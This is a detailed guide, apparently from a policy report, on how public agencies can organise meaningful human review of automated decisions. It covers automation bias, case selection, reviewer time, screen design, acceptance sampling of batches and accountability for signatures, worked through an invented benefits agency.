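The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment disagreed with the system most often, but this did not improve their decisions. The Allegheny workers disagreed less often but were better at choosing when to disagree. An agency should therefore care less about how many results its reviewers change than about whether those results were wrong.

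Independent information seems to be the most important condition, because without it a reviewer can only guess which results are wrong. But it is not sufficient. The Polish clerks could talk to the person and still changed almost nothing, and the radiologists could see the mammogram and were still misled by wrong suggestions. Experience probably helped the Allegheny workers, who knew how to read the raw records, but it did not protect the experienced radiologists.

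Some mistakes are also easier to see than others. A call worker who hears a frightening account of neglect has a strong reason to doubt a low score. A mammogram can be ambiguous, so a radiologist may treat the AI's rating as a reasonable second opinion. Repeatedly seeing a system make the same error can also make people too sceptical, so that they rely on it less even when it is right.

Many administrative decisions have no clear right answer, which makes reviewers' performance hard to measure. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that it is difficult to show a system unduly influenced someone when nobody knows what the right outcome was. Its example is fairness in hiring, which a developer may measure statistically, while EU discrimination law depends more on context and a judge's view of the case. An agency can count how often reviewers notice a wrong birth date, but two careful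 reviewers may disagree about whether a family's hardship justifies an exception without either having missed anything.

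## Setting up case-by-case review

An agency can give its reviewers independent information about each case, as the call workers in Allegheny County had, but only for as many cases as the reviewers have time to read. It therefore needs to decide which cases they will review, and how long they will have for each, before it designs the review screen and writes their rules.

### Choosing the cases

If the law requires a person to decide every case, the agency cannot choose which cases get human review. Otherwise, it can reserve its reviewers for cases where a mistake would do the most harm or where the system is most likely to make one.

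| Kind of case | Why a person should consider it | How the agency can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decision | Someone loses money, status or permission, and may not appeal | The recommended outcome |
| Discretion | Fixed rules cannot weigh hardship or other personal circumstances | The legal provision that applies |
| Vulnerable person | They may be unable to notice or contest a mistake | The file, a referral from staff, or the person's own request |
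| Effects hard to reverse | A correction may come after an eviction or a removal from the country | The type of decision |
| Unusual facts | The system may misread them | Conflicting records, empty fields, or comments from the applicant |

Software might treat unusual facts as warning signs when a reviewer would probably understand them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the examples of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like fraud and an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected.

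The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that a welfare system hand a case to an official when, for example, income records conflict with what the person declared. It also warns that systems often fail to detect cases they cannot handle. Applicants and front-desk staff should therefore be able to send a case to a reviewer too. This matters most for vulnerable people, who may not want to disclose an illness or a violent partner on a form. A box for requesting a human reviewer without giving a reason would let them avoid doing so.

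The simplest rule would be to review every refusal and no grants. At the invented agency, about one refusal in eight is wrong, compared with one grant in 50, so a reviewer encounters about six times as many errors in an hour spent on refusals as in an hour spent on grants. Wrong refusals can also leave people without money for rent or food.

This rule has three weaknesses. First, it ignores the 180 wrong grants. Second, it misses adverse decisions that look like grants, such as an award of $300 a month to someone entitled to $500. Third, a grant to one party sometimes harms another. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied requests to a Los Angeles court by companies that buy unpaid debts. When the court grants a request, the debtor may lose part of their wages, and only 6% of people sued over debts there respond to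 the lawsuit.

The third weakness is that reviewers who see only refusals know what the system recommended before they open the file. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests adding some people at random whom the system did not select, so that reviewers cannot trust its selection blindly. A better rule is to review every decision that is adverse to anyone, every grant with any of the other features in the table, and some grants chosen at random.

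### Matching time to cases

Suppose the law lets the hypothetical agency's system issue grants on its own, and managers allow reviewers 20 minutes per file. Reviewing the 1,000 refusals each month takes 20,000 of the reviewers' 28,800 minutes, which leaves enough time to review 440 grants.

The 20 minutes is an assumption, which a real agency should replace with a measurement. It could time several reviewers on real files of every kind, including long ones, and add an allowance for calls to applicants. Simple arithmetic can rule out some workloads. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) imagines someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, which would mean reading 21 pages a minute.

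Reviewers who have little time can approve defective requests, as happened at the Los Angeles court. Worledge and colleagues estimate that its attorneys spend about four minutes on each request. The files average about 55 pages, and the attorneys have to check more than a dozen legal requirements. Law students who applied detailed written guidelines to the same kind of file took 14.1 minutes. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had granted every one, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. More time alone might not have exposed all six, because the students also had an explicit list of what to check.

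Time pressure can also push decisions in one direction. Frakes and Wasserman (2014) studied 1.4 million applications to the US Patent Office in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* The office gives examiners less time per application as it promotes them. When an examiner's time fell by about half, their grant rate rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points, and they searched less for earlier inventions. An examiner must grant a patent unless they can explain why the application fails, so rejecting an application takes more work than granting it. At a benefits agency where a reviewer can accept a recommended refusal with one click, the same pressure would favour refusals.

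Managers should decide in advance how to handle a larger caseload, because otherwise the reviewers will probably just read faster. If refusals rose to 1,600 a month, reviewing them would take 32,000 minutes, more than the four reviewers have. The agency could hire a fifth reviewer, let some cases wait, or stop reviewing grants and cut the time for each refusal to 18 minutes.

The time budget does not determine how many errors reviewers catch. Assuming they catch 60% of the 120 wrong refusals, they correct 72 and 48 stand, while an assumed rate of 30% leaves 84 standing and only 36 corrected. In an experiment by Worledge and colleagues, law students working without AI rejected eight of 11 requests with the most serious defects, but they had up to ten minutes per case and knew they were in a study.

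The reviews take 333 hours a month at either rate, so an agency that raised its catch rate from 30% to 60% would help 36 more people a month without hiring anyone. It should also count the correct refusals that reviewers overturn. If they overturned 5% of the 880 correct refusals, which is also an assumption, 44 people a month would receive money they were not entitled to.

### Designing the screen and the sequence

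Researchers have tested three features of a review screen: quotations from the original documents, the order in which people see evidence and advice, and the wording of the advice. The case for making it equally easy to agree or disagree, and for requiring a written reason, rests mostly on indirect evidence and court rulings.

Reviewers need the original documents because summaries can be wrong. In 2024 the British Home Office tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists checked every summary before officials saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Officials who received the remaining summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, and the quality of their decisions seemed unchanged. But the trial was small, and officials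 never saw the summaries the specialists had removed.

The tool went into regular use in April 2026. An MP asked how the department kept faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. According to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister, Alex Norris, replied that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. He described regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, but did not mention any check of each summary before an official uses it.

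Some officials in the trial said they saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The software that Worledge and colleagues tested in Los Angeles recommends an answer for each legal requirement, quotes the passages it relied on and highlights them in the original file. Law students who used it were right about 5 percentage points more often than students without it and worked 26% faster.

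The gains were largest when students would otherwise have had to search many pages for a date or an amount. When they had to reason about who had owned a debt, both groups caught only three of six defects. The experiment compared the whole tool with no tool, so it does not isolate the effect of the quotations, but other research supports using them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out.

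The screen should list every document in the file and mark the ones the system did not use, because a quotation does not show what the system overlooked.

Reviewers should also form a view before they see the recommendation. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024) asked people in Spain to judge defendants from witness statements with help from a supposed AI system. In one case, the system contradicted the statements. Across two experiments, this wrong advice reduced accuracy most when people saw it before giving their own judgment.

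Many public bodies use screens that show officials the automated result before they judge the case themselves. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see the rating and then validate or modify it, without recording a view of their own. They disagree with the rating 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five prisoners rated high-risk go on to reoffend.

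Reviewers should also read the case file before they see an AI summary of it. *First Impressions* (2026) found that people who had already read customers' reviews of a product often did not change their opinion when they saw an AI summary. The summary influenced people more when they saw it before the reviews.

However, designs that make people think first do not always work. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, three such designs reduced overreliance on AI compared with simple explanations, but mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort. In *AI Watchdog*, which tested 373 people, three such designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often find the most effective designs frustrating.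 An annoyed reviewer may type anything to reach the next screen, so an agency should test the design on its own cases.

Hiding the recommendation also achieves nothing if every case in the queue is a recommended refusal, because the reviewer already knows what the recommendation is. If the invented agency added the 440 grants to the queue, they would make up 31% of the 1,440 files. A reviewer who always guessed "refusal" would still usually be right, but could no longer be certain.

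The wording of the advice can also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. They chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men when a biased system recommended what to do, but their decisions stayed unbiased when it only flagged information. A benefits screen could likewise show "declared income and employer's figure differ" instead of "refuse".

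Agreeing with the system should take as much effort as disagreeing. Privacy International, a campaign group, objects that a Home Office tool for choosing the next step in immigration cases requires officials to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change their decision after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one. In a statement that the ICO quotes, the Home Office says the tool only makes recommendations and there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. That statement does not address the complaint that accepting takes less work. The objection is based on the tool's design, not on a measurement of its effect, but the behaviour of patent examiners makes it plausible.

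Equal effort means the same number of clicks, the same amount of explanation and the same need for a supervisor's approval, whichever way the reviewer decides. If time runs out, the case should stay undecided. The software in the Los Angeles experiment marked unfinished items as satisfied, which was convenient for a study but would be dangerous in a queue of real cases.

The reviewer should then write a sentence or two naming the fact that settled the case and the document it came from. ICO's *Human review*, a guide to controls on AI systems, tells organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. But requiring reasons only for overrides discourages reviewers from overriding, so they should explain agreements too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* summarises the best experimental support, a finding that people relied less on AI when they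 had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong. The legal support is stronger, since Indian and Canadian courts look to the written reasons for signs that an official considered the case. The software should not fill in the reasons, because they would then show nothing about what the reviewer thought.

### Protecting the freedom to disagree

A good screen will not help reviewers whose managers reward them for speed. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff could override the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because performance targets put volume before accuracy. An agency should therefore cap the number of cases each reviewer handles per shift instead of setting a minimum. If a reviewer seems slow, a manager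 can read a few of their files to find out why.

Penalties for overrides can be informal. Clerks at Polish job centres learned from their handbook that the system recorded every change. A clerk cited by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct results "because the Ministry will check it". The AEPD also treats a limit on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute as a possible sign of pressure. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be no better, since reviewers could meet it by changing correct decisions.

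Managers still have to check reviewers' work, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges that such monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the system. The risk is smaller if managers treat wrongly agreeing with the system as seriously as wrongly overriding it. They should also distinguish an honest mistake about a difficult file from a failure to open it.

Reviewers need a way to escalate cases they cannot settle. The EDPS advises institutions to have a written procedure for resolving disagreements between reviewers, or between a reviewer and a system's high-confidence result. The person who resolves the disagreement should read the file and have the power to decide. Reviewers who are unsure should be able to escalate a case as easily when they are inclined to accept the system's result as when they are inclined to override it.

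These protections reduce the time left for reading grants. If the hypothetical agency escalates 50 cases a month at 30 minutes each, it uses 1,500 minutes. A second, independent review of 100 decisions that would end someone's main income, at 20 minutes each, uses another 2,000. The agency could then read 265 grants instead of 440.

Finally, a reviewer who sees the same mistake in several files should be able to stop the queue, because correcting only those files would leave the mistake in cases that nobody reviews. The agency can limit the pause to decisions that depend on the faulty rule and keep making urgent payments. It should name the person who can restart the queue and require them to check earlier decisions for the same mistake. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as manual processing, and on how long it will last. The invented agency could not process all 10,000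 cases by hand, so it would need to know which ones could wait.

### One refused claim, from recommendation to record

The invented agency pays a benefit to people whose monthly income is below $1,500. Ms Novak claims it for March. Her employer reported paying her $2,150 that month, so the system recommends refusal. An AI summary correctly states that her payslip "confirms March pay of $2,150". The system finds no conflict in the records and flags nothing unusual.

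The claim goes to a reviewer because the decision would be adverse. The reviewer, who has delegated power to decide it, first sees the claim form and the payslip, but not the summary or the recommendation. The $2,150 on the payslip consists of $1,250 in wages for March and $900 in back pay for December to February. Under the benefit's rules, back pay counts towards the months when the person earned it. The reviewer records a provisional view that Ms Novak's income for March was $1,250 and that she qualifies.

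The screen then shows the summary and recommendation. The reviewer sees that the system used the payslip total, checks the rule on back pay, and grants the claim. They also report the mistake, because the system may be treating other people's back pay the same way. The table compares this record with the one an empty review would leave.

| Item on file | Empty review | Real review |
|---|---|---|
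| Documents opened | None | Claim form and March payslip |
| View before the recommendation | None | Qualifies; income $1,250 |
| System's recommendation | Refuse; income $2,150 | Refuse; income $2,150 |
| Decision | Refused | Granted |
| Reason | "Reviewed. Income exceeds limit." | "Payslip shows $900 is back pay for December to February. March income is $1,250, below the limit." |
| Time on the case | 40 seconds | 17 minutes |
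| Follow-up | None | Reported the back-pay error |

A real review could also have ended in refusal. If the $900 had been overtime that Ms Novak worked in March, the reviewer might have written: "Payslip shows $900 overtime worked in March, so all $2,150 counts." She could then have checked this against her records and disputed it if the overtime was from another month. "Income exceeds limit" would have given her little to check, since she did receive $2,150 in March.

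## Setting up batch approval

After spending 20 minutes on each of the month's 1,000 refusals, the invented agency's reviewers have time to read 440 of its 9,000 recommended grants. Even if the law lets the system issue grants on its own, someone has to decide whether the month's grants are accurate enough to release. Manufacturers have faced the same problem with large shipments of parts since the 1920s, and an agency can adapt their method, acceptance sampling:

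1. Define a batch of truly similar cases.
2. Remove the exceptions and send them to per-case review.
3. Draw a random sample that includes files from each important group of applicants.
4. Review every sampled file in full.
5. Compare the number of errors with a limit set before the draw, and hold the batch if it exceeds the limit.
6. Otherwise, correct the errors and sign for the batch.
7. Keep the legal power, and the records, to reopen the batch later.

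### How acceptance sampling works

The method began in the Bell System, the American telephone network. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, showed how a buyer could decide, without testing every item, whether to accept a delivery. Their later paper, *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), sets out the procedure. An inspector tests a random sample from a lot, which is a group of similar items from a common source. If the number of defects is within a fixed limit, the buyer accepts the lot. If not, the inspector tests every remaining item. In double sampling, the inspector follows a borderline result by testing a second sample and comparing the combined number of defects with a second limit.

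Any such limit involves two risks. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot with the highest defect rate the buyer will tolerate. Dodge and Romig set this risk at 10%. The producer's risk is the chance of failing a lot of ordinary quality. In one of their examples, the buyer of a 1,000-item lot tolerates at most 3% defects, and the usual rate is 0.45%. The inspector could test 75 items and allow no defects, or test 170 and allow two. Both plans accept a lot with 3% defects one time in ten, but the first fails 29% of ordinary lots and the second only 4%, so the second requires less testing overall. An agency that allows no errors in a small sample may therefore seem strict but catch no more bad batches than one that reads more files and allows a few errors.

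The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) lists "administrative procedures" among the things people can inspect this way, as does its civilian successor from the standards body ASTM. This gives some support for using the method on office work, although a standard for inspecting products cannot settle what an agency owes an applicant.

### Defining the batch

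Dodge and Romig advised against combining items made under different conditions. An agency's batch should contain grants made under the same legal provision, from the same kinds of evidence, by the same version of the software. Suppose an update halfway through the month raises the error rate from zero to 4%. A sample from the whole month would put the rate at about 2%, which is the correct average but doesn't show that every error came from the new version.

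Canada's immigration department groups some of its files by legal requirements. Global Affairs Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* describes a system that sorts work permit applications by the rules for each subprogramme and participating country. As with visitor visas, the system automates only the approval of eligibility in routine cases.

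The agency should next remove from the batch any grants that need individual review, including any award for less than the person claimed. The ICO's draft guidance notes that similar decisions can affect some people significantly and others hardly at all. Organisations that cannot reliably tell who will be significantly affected should apply the legal safeguards to everyone.

Reviewers must remove exceptions before drawing the sample. If they set aside awkward files afterwards, the sample will look better than the batch. Each exception also takes 20 minutes that could have gone to a sampled file, so removing 100 grants would leave time for a sample of 340. For simplicity, the calculations below assume that all 9,000 grants stay in the batch.

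### Drawing and reading the sample

A random number generator can replace the numbered chips that Dodge and Romig described drawing from a mixing bowl. The first 440 files of the month are not a random sample, and neither are 440 that a manager picks. The agency should draw the files after the system's results are locked but before anyone releases them. If the system uses a language model, the agency must not rerun the cases after the draw, because the new results could differ from the ones the reviewers checked.

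A purely random sample may include very few people from a small group. Suppose 450 of the 9,000 applicants applied in a minority language. A sample of 440 files would include about 22 of theirs, and even if all 22 were correct, as many as one in eight of the group's grants could be wrong. The agency could instead draw 100 files from this group and 340 from everyone else, then weight the results. If it found six errors among the 100 and five among the 340, the error rates would be 6% and 1.5%. The group makes up 5% of the batch, so the overall rate would be 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 1.5%, or about 1.7%. Dividing 11 errors by 440 files would give 2.5%, which is too high.

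More frequent sampling reveals new faults sooner. For the work permit system, immigration staff fully assess a random sample of applications twice a week, and the department plans targeted reviews if the data show irregularities. For visitor visas, the department sends some applications selected for automatic approval to full human review instead, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) offers some theoretical support for continuing random checks. It used them to control errors in AI labels for cells in tissue images, even as the labelling process changed, while up to 70% of the cells skipped expert review. However, its guarantee on errors applies to the long run, not to any particular month's batch.

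Reviewers should read each sampled file as carefully as in per-case review, and form a view before they see the system's recommendation. To reduce automation bias, the Canadian department leaves the system's sorting rules out of the manual for its work permit staff. This may make their checks more independent, but European and British regulators expect reviewers to understand how the system works. An agency could satisfy both aims by showing reviewers the rules only after they record a provisional decision.

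### What 440 files can show

Suppose the reviewers find nine errors in a simple random sample of 440 grants. In the table, N is the number of grants in the batch, n the number in the sample, x the number of errors found, and D the number of people affected by a particular fault.

| Question | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What is the likely error rate? | p = x/n | 9/440, or about 2% |
| What is the 95% range? | (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 | 1.1% to 3.8% |
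| How high could the rate be if reviewers found no errors? | 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n | 0.7% |
| How likely is the sample to miss a fault completely? | About (1 − n/N)^D | 10% if D is 45 |

The range corresponds to about 97 to 346 wrong grants. The true number is 180, so 171 remain after the reviewers correct the nine they found. The agency has learned a lot about its system, but the batch's error rate has fallen only from 2% to 1.9%.

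If the reviewers found no errors in a sample of 440, the batch could still contain about 60 wrong grants. If it contained more, a sample of that size would include at least one error 95% of the time.

Errors concentrated in a small group are easier to miss. Suppose the system overlooks pensions from one foreign country, and 45 people in the batch receive them. A sample of 440 would miss all 45 about one time in ten, and a sample of 100 about six times in ten. The larger sample would contain two of the 45 on average, and reviewers might treat these as isolated mistakes unless they record the cause of each error and look for others like it.

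The certainty of these results depends mainly on how many files reviewers read, not on what share of the batch they read. If the agency divided the month into four weekly batches and read 110 files from each, a batch with no errors in its sample could still have an error rate of about 2.7%. Weekly batches would let the agency stop a fault sooner but leave it less certain about each batch.

### Setting the limit

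The agency now needs to decide how many errors are too many. If it wants at most a 10% chance of releasing a batch in which 3.5% of the grants, or 315, are wrong, it can allow up to ten errors in a sample of 440. OriginLab's *Algorithm for Acceptance Sampling Analysis* gives the formula for the chance that a batch passes, which is the hypergeometric probability of finding no more errors than the limit. The table shows the results, assuming reviewers catch every error in the files they read.

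| Actual error rate | Wrong grants in the batch | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99% |
| 2% | 180 | About three in four |
| 3% | 270 | 22% |
| 3.5% | 315 | 9% |
| 5% | 450 | Under 1% |

The batch with nine errors passes. But at the agency's usual error rate of 2%, about one batch in four would fail by chance. This risk of failing an acceptable batch is called the producer's risk, and *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% as the customary level. To reduce the risk to 5% without passing more bad batches, the agency would have to read about twice as many files.

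The agency should set the error limit before drawing the sample, because payments are due and everyone involved will want the batch to pass. A manager who sees an eleventh error might decide it was too minor to count, or might order a new sample. Allowing a second, unplanned sample would almost double the chance of releasing a batch with 3.5% errors. The agency should also define an error in advance and decide which kinds are serious enough to stop the batch on their own, since paying an ineligible person should count for more than misspelling a street name.

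Deciding what to do with a batch that fails is harder. Dodge and Romig's inspectors would test everything left, but reading the other 8,560 files at 20 minutes each would take the four reviewers almost six months. The agency could instead hold the batch, find the cause, correct the affected cases and draw a new sample under a rule written in advance. It might have to make urgent payments provisionally in the meantime. In manufacturing, the expense of full inspection encourages producers to prevent defects. If the agency routinely released failed batches because it had no time to check them, its managers would have less reason to fix the system.

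Under the Department of Defense's standard, inspectors also switch to a stricter plan after two lots fail within five consecutive lots. If five lots then fail under the stricter plan, they stop accepting lots by sample until someone has corrected the problem. For an agency with monthly batches, five more failures would take at least five months, so it should stop much sooner.

### When reviewers miss errors

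Dodge and Romig's calculations assume that inspectors never overlook a defect. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, as in the example of case-by-case review, they will find about five of the roughly nine errors in a typical sample and estimate the error rate at 1.2% when it is 2%.

An agency that knows its reviewers' catch rate can estimate the actual number of errors in a sample by dividing the number found by that rate. Nine errors found at a catch rate of 60% suggest that the sample contained about 15, which would mean an error rate of 3.4%, or around 307 wrong grants. Finding no errors would be consistent with about 100 wrong grants instead of 60. At the same catch rate, a batch with 3.5% errors would pass the limit about two times in three, although the agency had designed the limit to stop such batches at least nine times in ten.

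To estimate the catch rate, the agency could seed errors or have a second person read some files independently. The second reading would also help identify correct grants that the first reviewer marked as wrong, but it takes time. If two people read every sampled file, the agency would have time to review a sample of only 220.

### Signing and reopening

When the official signs, the agency should have a fixed list of the cases in the batch, the software version that decided them, the sample results and the limit. It also needs to keep each case's data searchable. If a reviewer later discovers the pension fault, the agency can find all 45 people without reading 9,000 files.

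The agency should still be able to correct a batch after a reviewer signs it. However, the law may limit its power to withdraw a grant, so it should check those limits before adopting batch approval. When someone has received too little, the agency can raise the award and pay the difference. Withdrawing or reducing a grant is an adverse decision, so a reviewer should consider each of those cases separately, even if the same fault affected them all.

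A legislature can combine sampling with the power to recover money, as US rules on government payments do. The United States Code's *Audits by agencies* allows the head of a federal agency to have staff check a statistical sample of payment vouchers instead of every one. An official who certifies a payment in good faith is not liable for an error in a voucher outside the sample, as long as the agency diligently tries to recover the money. The recipient must still return a wrong payment. In 2003 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) described a limit of $2,500 per voucher.

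In an earlier decision, *GSA's Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices by Statistical Sampling*, GAO told the government's property agency that a valid sampling plan needs careful design and documentation. The plan must sample from all the invoices that staff do not check in full and focus more effort where the risk is greater. These requirements are sensible for benefit grants too, but someone who depends on a benefit has much more at stake than a utility company with a disputed invoice.

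### When a sample is enough

Reviewing a sample measures the system's error rate, but the reviewers do not consider the circumstances of anyone whose file they did not draw. Dodge and Romig acknowledged that a buyer of manufactured goods who relies on sampling gives up the chance to make sure that each item is sound. Under the Department of Defense's standard, an acceptable defect rate does not give a supplier the right to deliver any defective item. Likewise, an agency that tolerates a 2% error rate still owes every applicant a correct decision.

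Sampling is most defensible when a decision gives the applicant what they asked for, follows fixed rules that leave no room for discretion, and can be corrected later. An example is granting a small monthly payment that depends only on age and residence. The law must still allow the system to decide alone, as German tax law does in combination with random checks.

Even a grant may be hard to reverse if the applicant has spent the money. Someone on a low income who receives $200 a month by mistake for two years could face a debt of $4,800. An agency can reduce this harm by checking grants early and, if the law allows, by not reclaiming money it paid through its own mistake.

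Some favourable decisions are dangerous to other people. If one wrongly granted firearms licence in 10,000 is too many, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 files without finding an error to be 95% sure that the rate was lower. Most agencies could not read that many, and even at a lower rate, one wrongly granted licence could lead to a death.

A low error rate is not enough to justify approving adverse decisions by sample. If the invented agency improved its refusals until only 1% were wrong, a sample could support releasing them, but about ten people a month would still be wrongly refused money without anyone having considered their case. Sampling is also poorly suited to cases where a statute requires an official to approve each one, as the Indian tax rulings illustrate, or where Canada's Directive requires a human to make the final decision.

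### Similar cases and language models

Rule-based software handles cases with the same recorded facts the same way. If it misreads back pay in one case, it will probably do so in others, and the agency can search for those cases. A language model may make a mistake in one file and handle a nearly identical file correctly. The sample still gives a valid error rate, but finding one error may not help the agency much in finding the others.

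*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of consistency in 18 models. The researchers wrote 136 groups of four simple questions. The questions in each group had the same logic but differed in details such as names, clause order or image layout. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers calculated how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a group four times.

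GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, answered correctly 97.8% of the time on a single try and scored 92.4% for 16 right answers in a row. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its group. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any wrong answers had them on only one of the four questions.

The test questions were puzzles rather than benefit claims, and the researchers kept only those that at least one model had gotten wrong during development, so the error rates don't predict how a model would perform at an agency. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, so a model might do better on typed forms. But reading text in images was among the models' weaker skills, and many case files contain scanned payslips or handwritten letters.

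Research on legal questions has found similar problems. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, gave models from 2024 the facts and arguments of 500 hard disputes. The models sometimes gave different answers about who should win when asked exactly the same question again. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes other research in which slight changes in wording led to markedly different legal answers. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the quality of the arguments could sway newer models. An applicant with help from an adviser might therefore do better than one with the same facts and no help.

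An agency could run each case several times and send those with conflicting results to a reviewer. *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. Cases on which a model gave conflicting verdicts were more likely to get a different verdict when the researchers presented them differently. But the relationship was weak to moderate, and repetition will not reveal an error that the model makes every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors in the puzzle experiment were mostly of this kind. Its chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries was 97.9%, hardly higher than its 97.5% chance of being right all four times.

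The agency should also compare grants with refusals. Reviewers who see only a batch of grants cannot tell that the system refused someone with the same relevant facts. Staff could search for pairs of applicants with matching facts but different outcomes. They could also change an irrelevant detail in a test case, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the outcome changes. A more cautious design would have the model extract facts from documents and leave the decision to fixed rules. The model could still misread a payslip, but the same rules would apply to every applicant.

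### Could a sampled batch be more accurate than hurried reviews?

Supporters of batch approval can argue that an agency with too few reviewers makes fewer mistakes by reading some files properly than by rushing through them all. The table compares the two approaches at the invented agency, on the assumption that reviewers catch 30% of errors when they spend 2.88 minutes on a file and 60% when they spend 20 minutes, and that they wrongly change 1% of correct decisions at either speed.

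| | Every case, hurriedly | All refusals and 440 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Files read | 10,000 | 1,440 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 36 | 72 |
| Wrong grants corrected | 54 | 5 |
| Correct decisions wrongly changed | 97 | 13 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 307 | 236 |

On these assumptions, hurried review leaves slightly more wrong decisions than the 300 the agency started with. About 88 of the 97 harmful changes would turn correct grants into refusals. Most of the sampled approach's advantage comes from giving more time to refusals, since the sample itself corrects only about five grants. But if reviewers never changed a correct decision, hurried review would do better, leaving 210 errors compared with 223 under the sampled approach.

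Case-by-case review can be inconsistent too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on a British medical examination in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass or fail results. It also cites a study in which 28 people graded computing assignments using the same scoring guide, with almost no agreement. Checking a payslip leaves less room for opinion than grading, but four hurried reviewers could easily treat similar hardship claims differently.

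The main reply is that a person has a right to a decision on their own case, however accurate the agency is on average. A lower overall error rate does not help someone who was wrongly refused housing support. A buyer who checks only a sample of a factory's goods accepts the risk of missed defects for themselves, but officials who check only a sample of cases place the risk of missed errors on applicants.

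This reply is strong for refusals but much weaker for simple grants, because an applicant whose file nobody read has still received what they asked for. It also does not show that a 2.88-minute glance is a meaningful review. If the law gives applicants a right to individual consideration, the agency needs enough reviewers to provide it. If the agency believes automatic grants with random checks would serve people better, it should ask the legislature to authorise them.

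## Deciding who signs and what the signature means

An official at the invented agency signs to release 9,000 grants after reviewers have read 440 of the files. The official did not design the software, has seen almost none of the cases, and had no say in how many reviewers the agency employs. But if the agency records only that signature, anyone investigating a mistake will probably start with the official, and may stop there. The agency should decide beforehand what each signature covers and who is responsible for everything else.

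### Four responsibilities

| Responsibility | Who should hold it | What that person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| The individual outcome | The reviewer who considered the case and has delegated power to decide it | Change the result in that case |
| The batch | An operations manager who did not review the sampled files | Hold the batch, or reopen it later |
| The system | The senior official in charge of the programme, with a lawyer's written advice | Change the decision rules or switch the system off |
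| The resources | The head of the agency, or whoever sets its budget and staffing | Hire reviewers, cap caseloads or let cases wait |

If the system decides a case alone, no person can be held accountable for how well it was judged. The agency should still name an official who can reopen the case and change the result.

Suppose a reviewer who had 2.88 minutes to check Ms Novak's claim had refused it because the software counted her $900 of back pay as income for March. The reviewer would be responsible for the refusal only to the extent that someone could have checked the payslip in that time. The programme's senior official would be responsible for the software's error, and the agency head for the time limit. If the agency recorded only the reviewer's name, it might retrain the reviewer but leave the software and the time limit unchanged.

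One person often cannot hold all four responsibilities because nobody has both the knowledge and the power. A reviewer who knows the file cannot hire colleagues or rewrite the software. The agency head can do both, but cannot read 10,000 files a month. The responsibilities can also conflict. A manager responsible for both the budget and the batch has a reason to overlook an eleventh error in the sample, because holding the batch would take up staff time. In an office that handles 50 licences a month, a director could reasonably decide cases and set staffing, as long as someone else checks a sample of the director's decisions.

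Dividing responsibility could also let everyone blame someone else. Canada's Directive and Finland's legislation reduce this risk by making particular officials answer for the system, though the Directive leaves reviewers' workload to managers. The agency head should therefore answer for whether the whole arrangement works. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Insight 2* says that leaders of large teams have to delegate functions but are still accountable for their teams' work, and that this accountability increases with seniority. Reviewers also need a way to report in writing that they cannot read the files in the time available. The agency head would then have to add staff, reduce the caseload or record a reason for doing neither.

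### What each signer can truthfully state

| Approval | A truthful statement |
|---|---|
| Per-case review | "I read Ms Novak's claim form and March payslip, considered the recommended refusal, and granted the claim because $900 was back pay for earlier months." |
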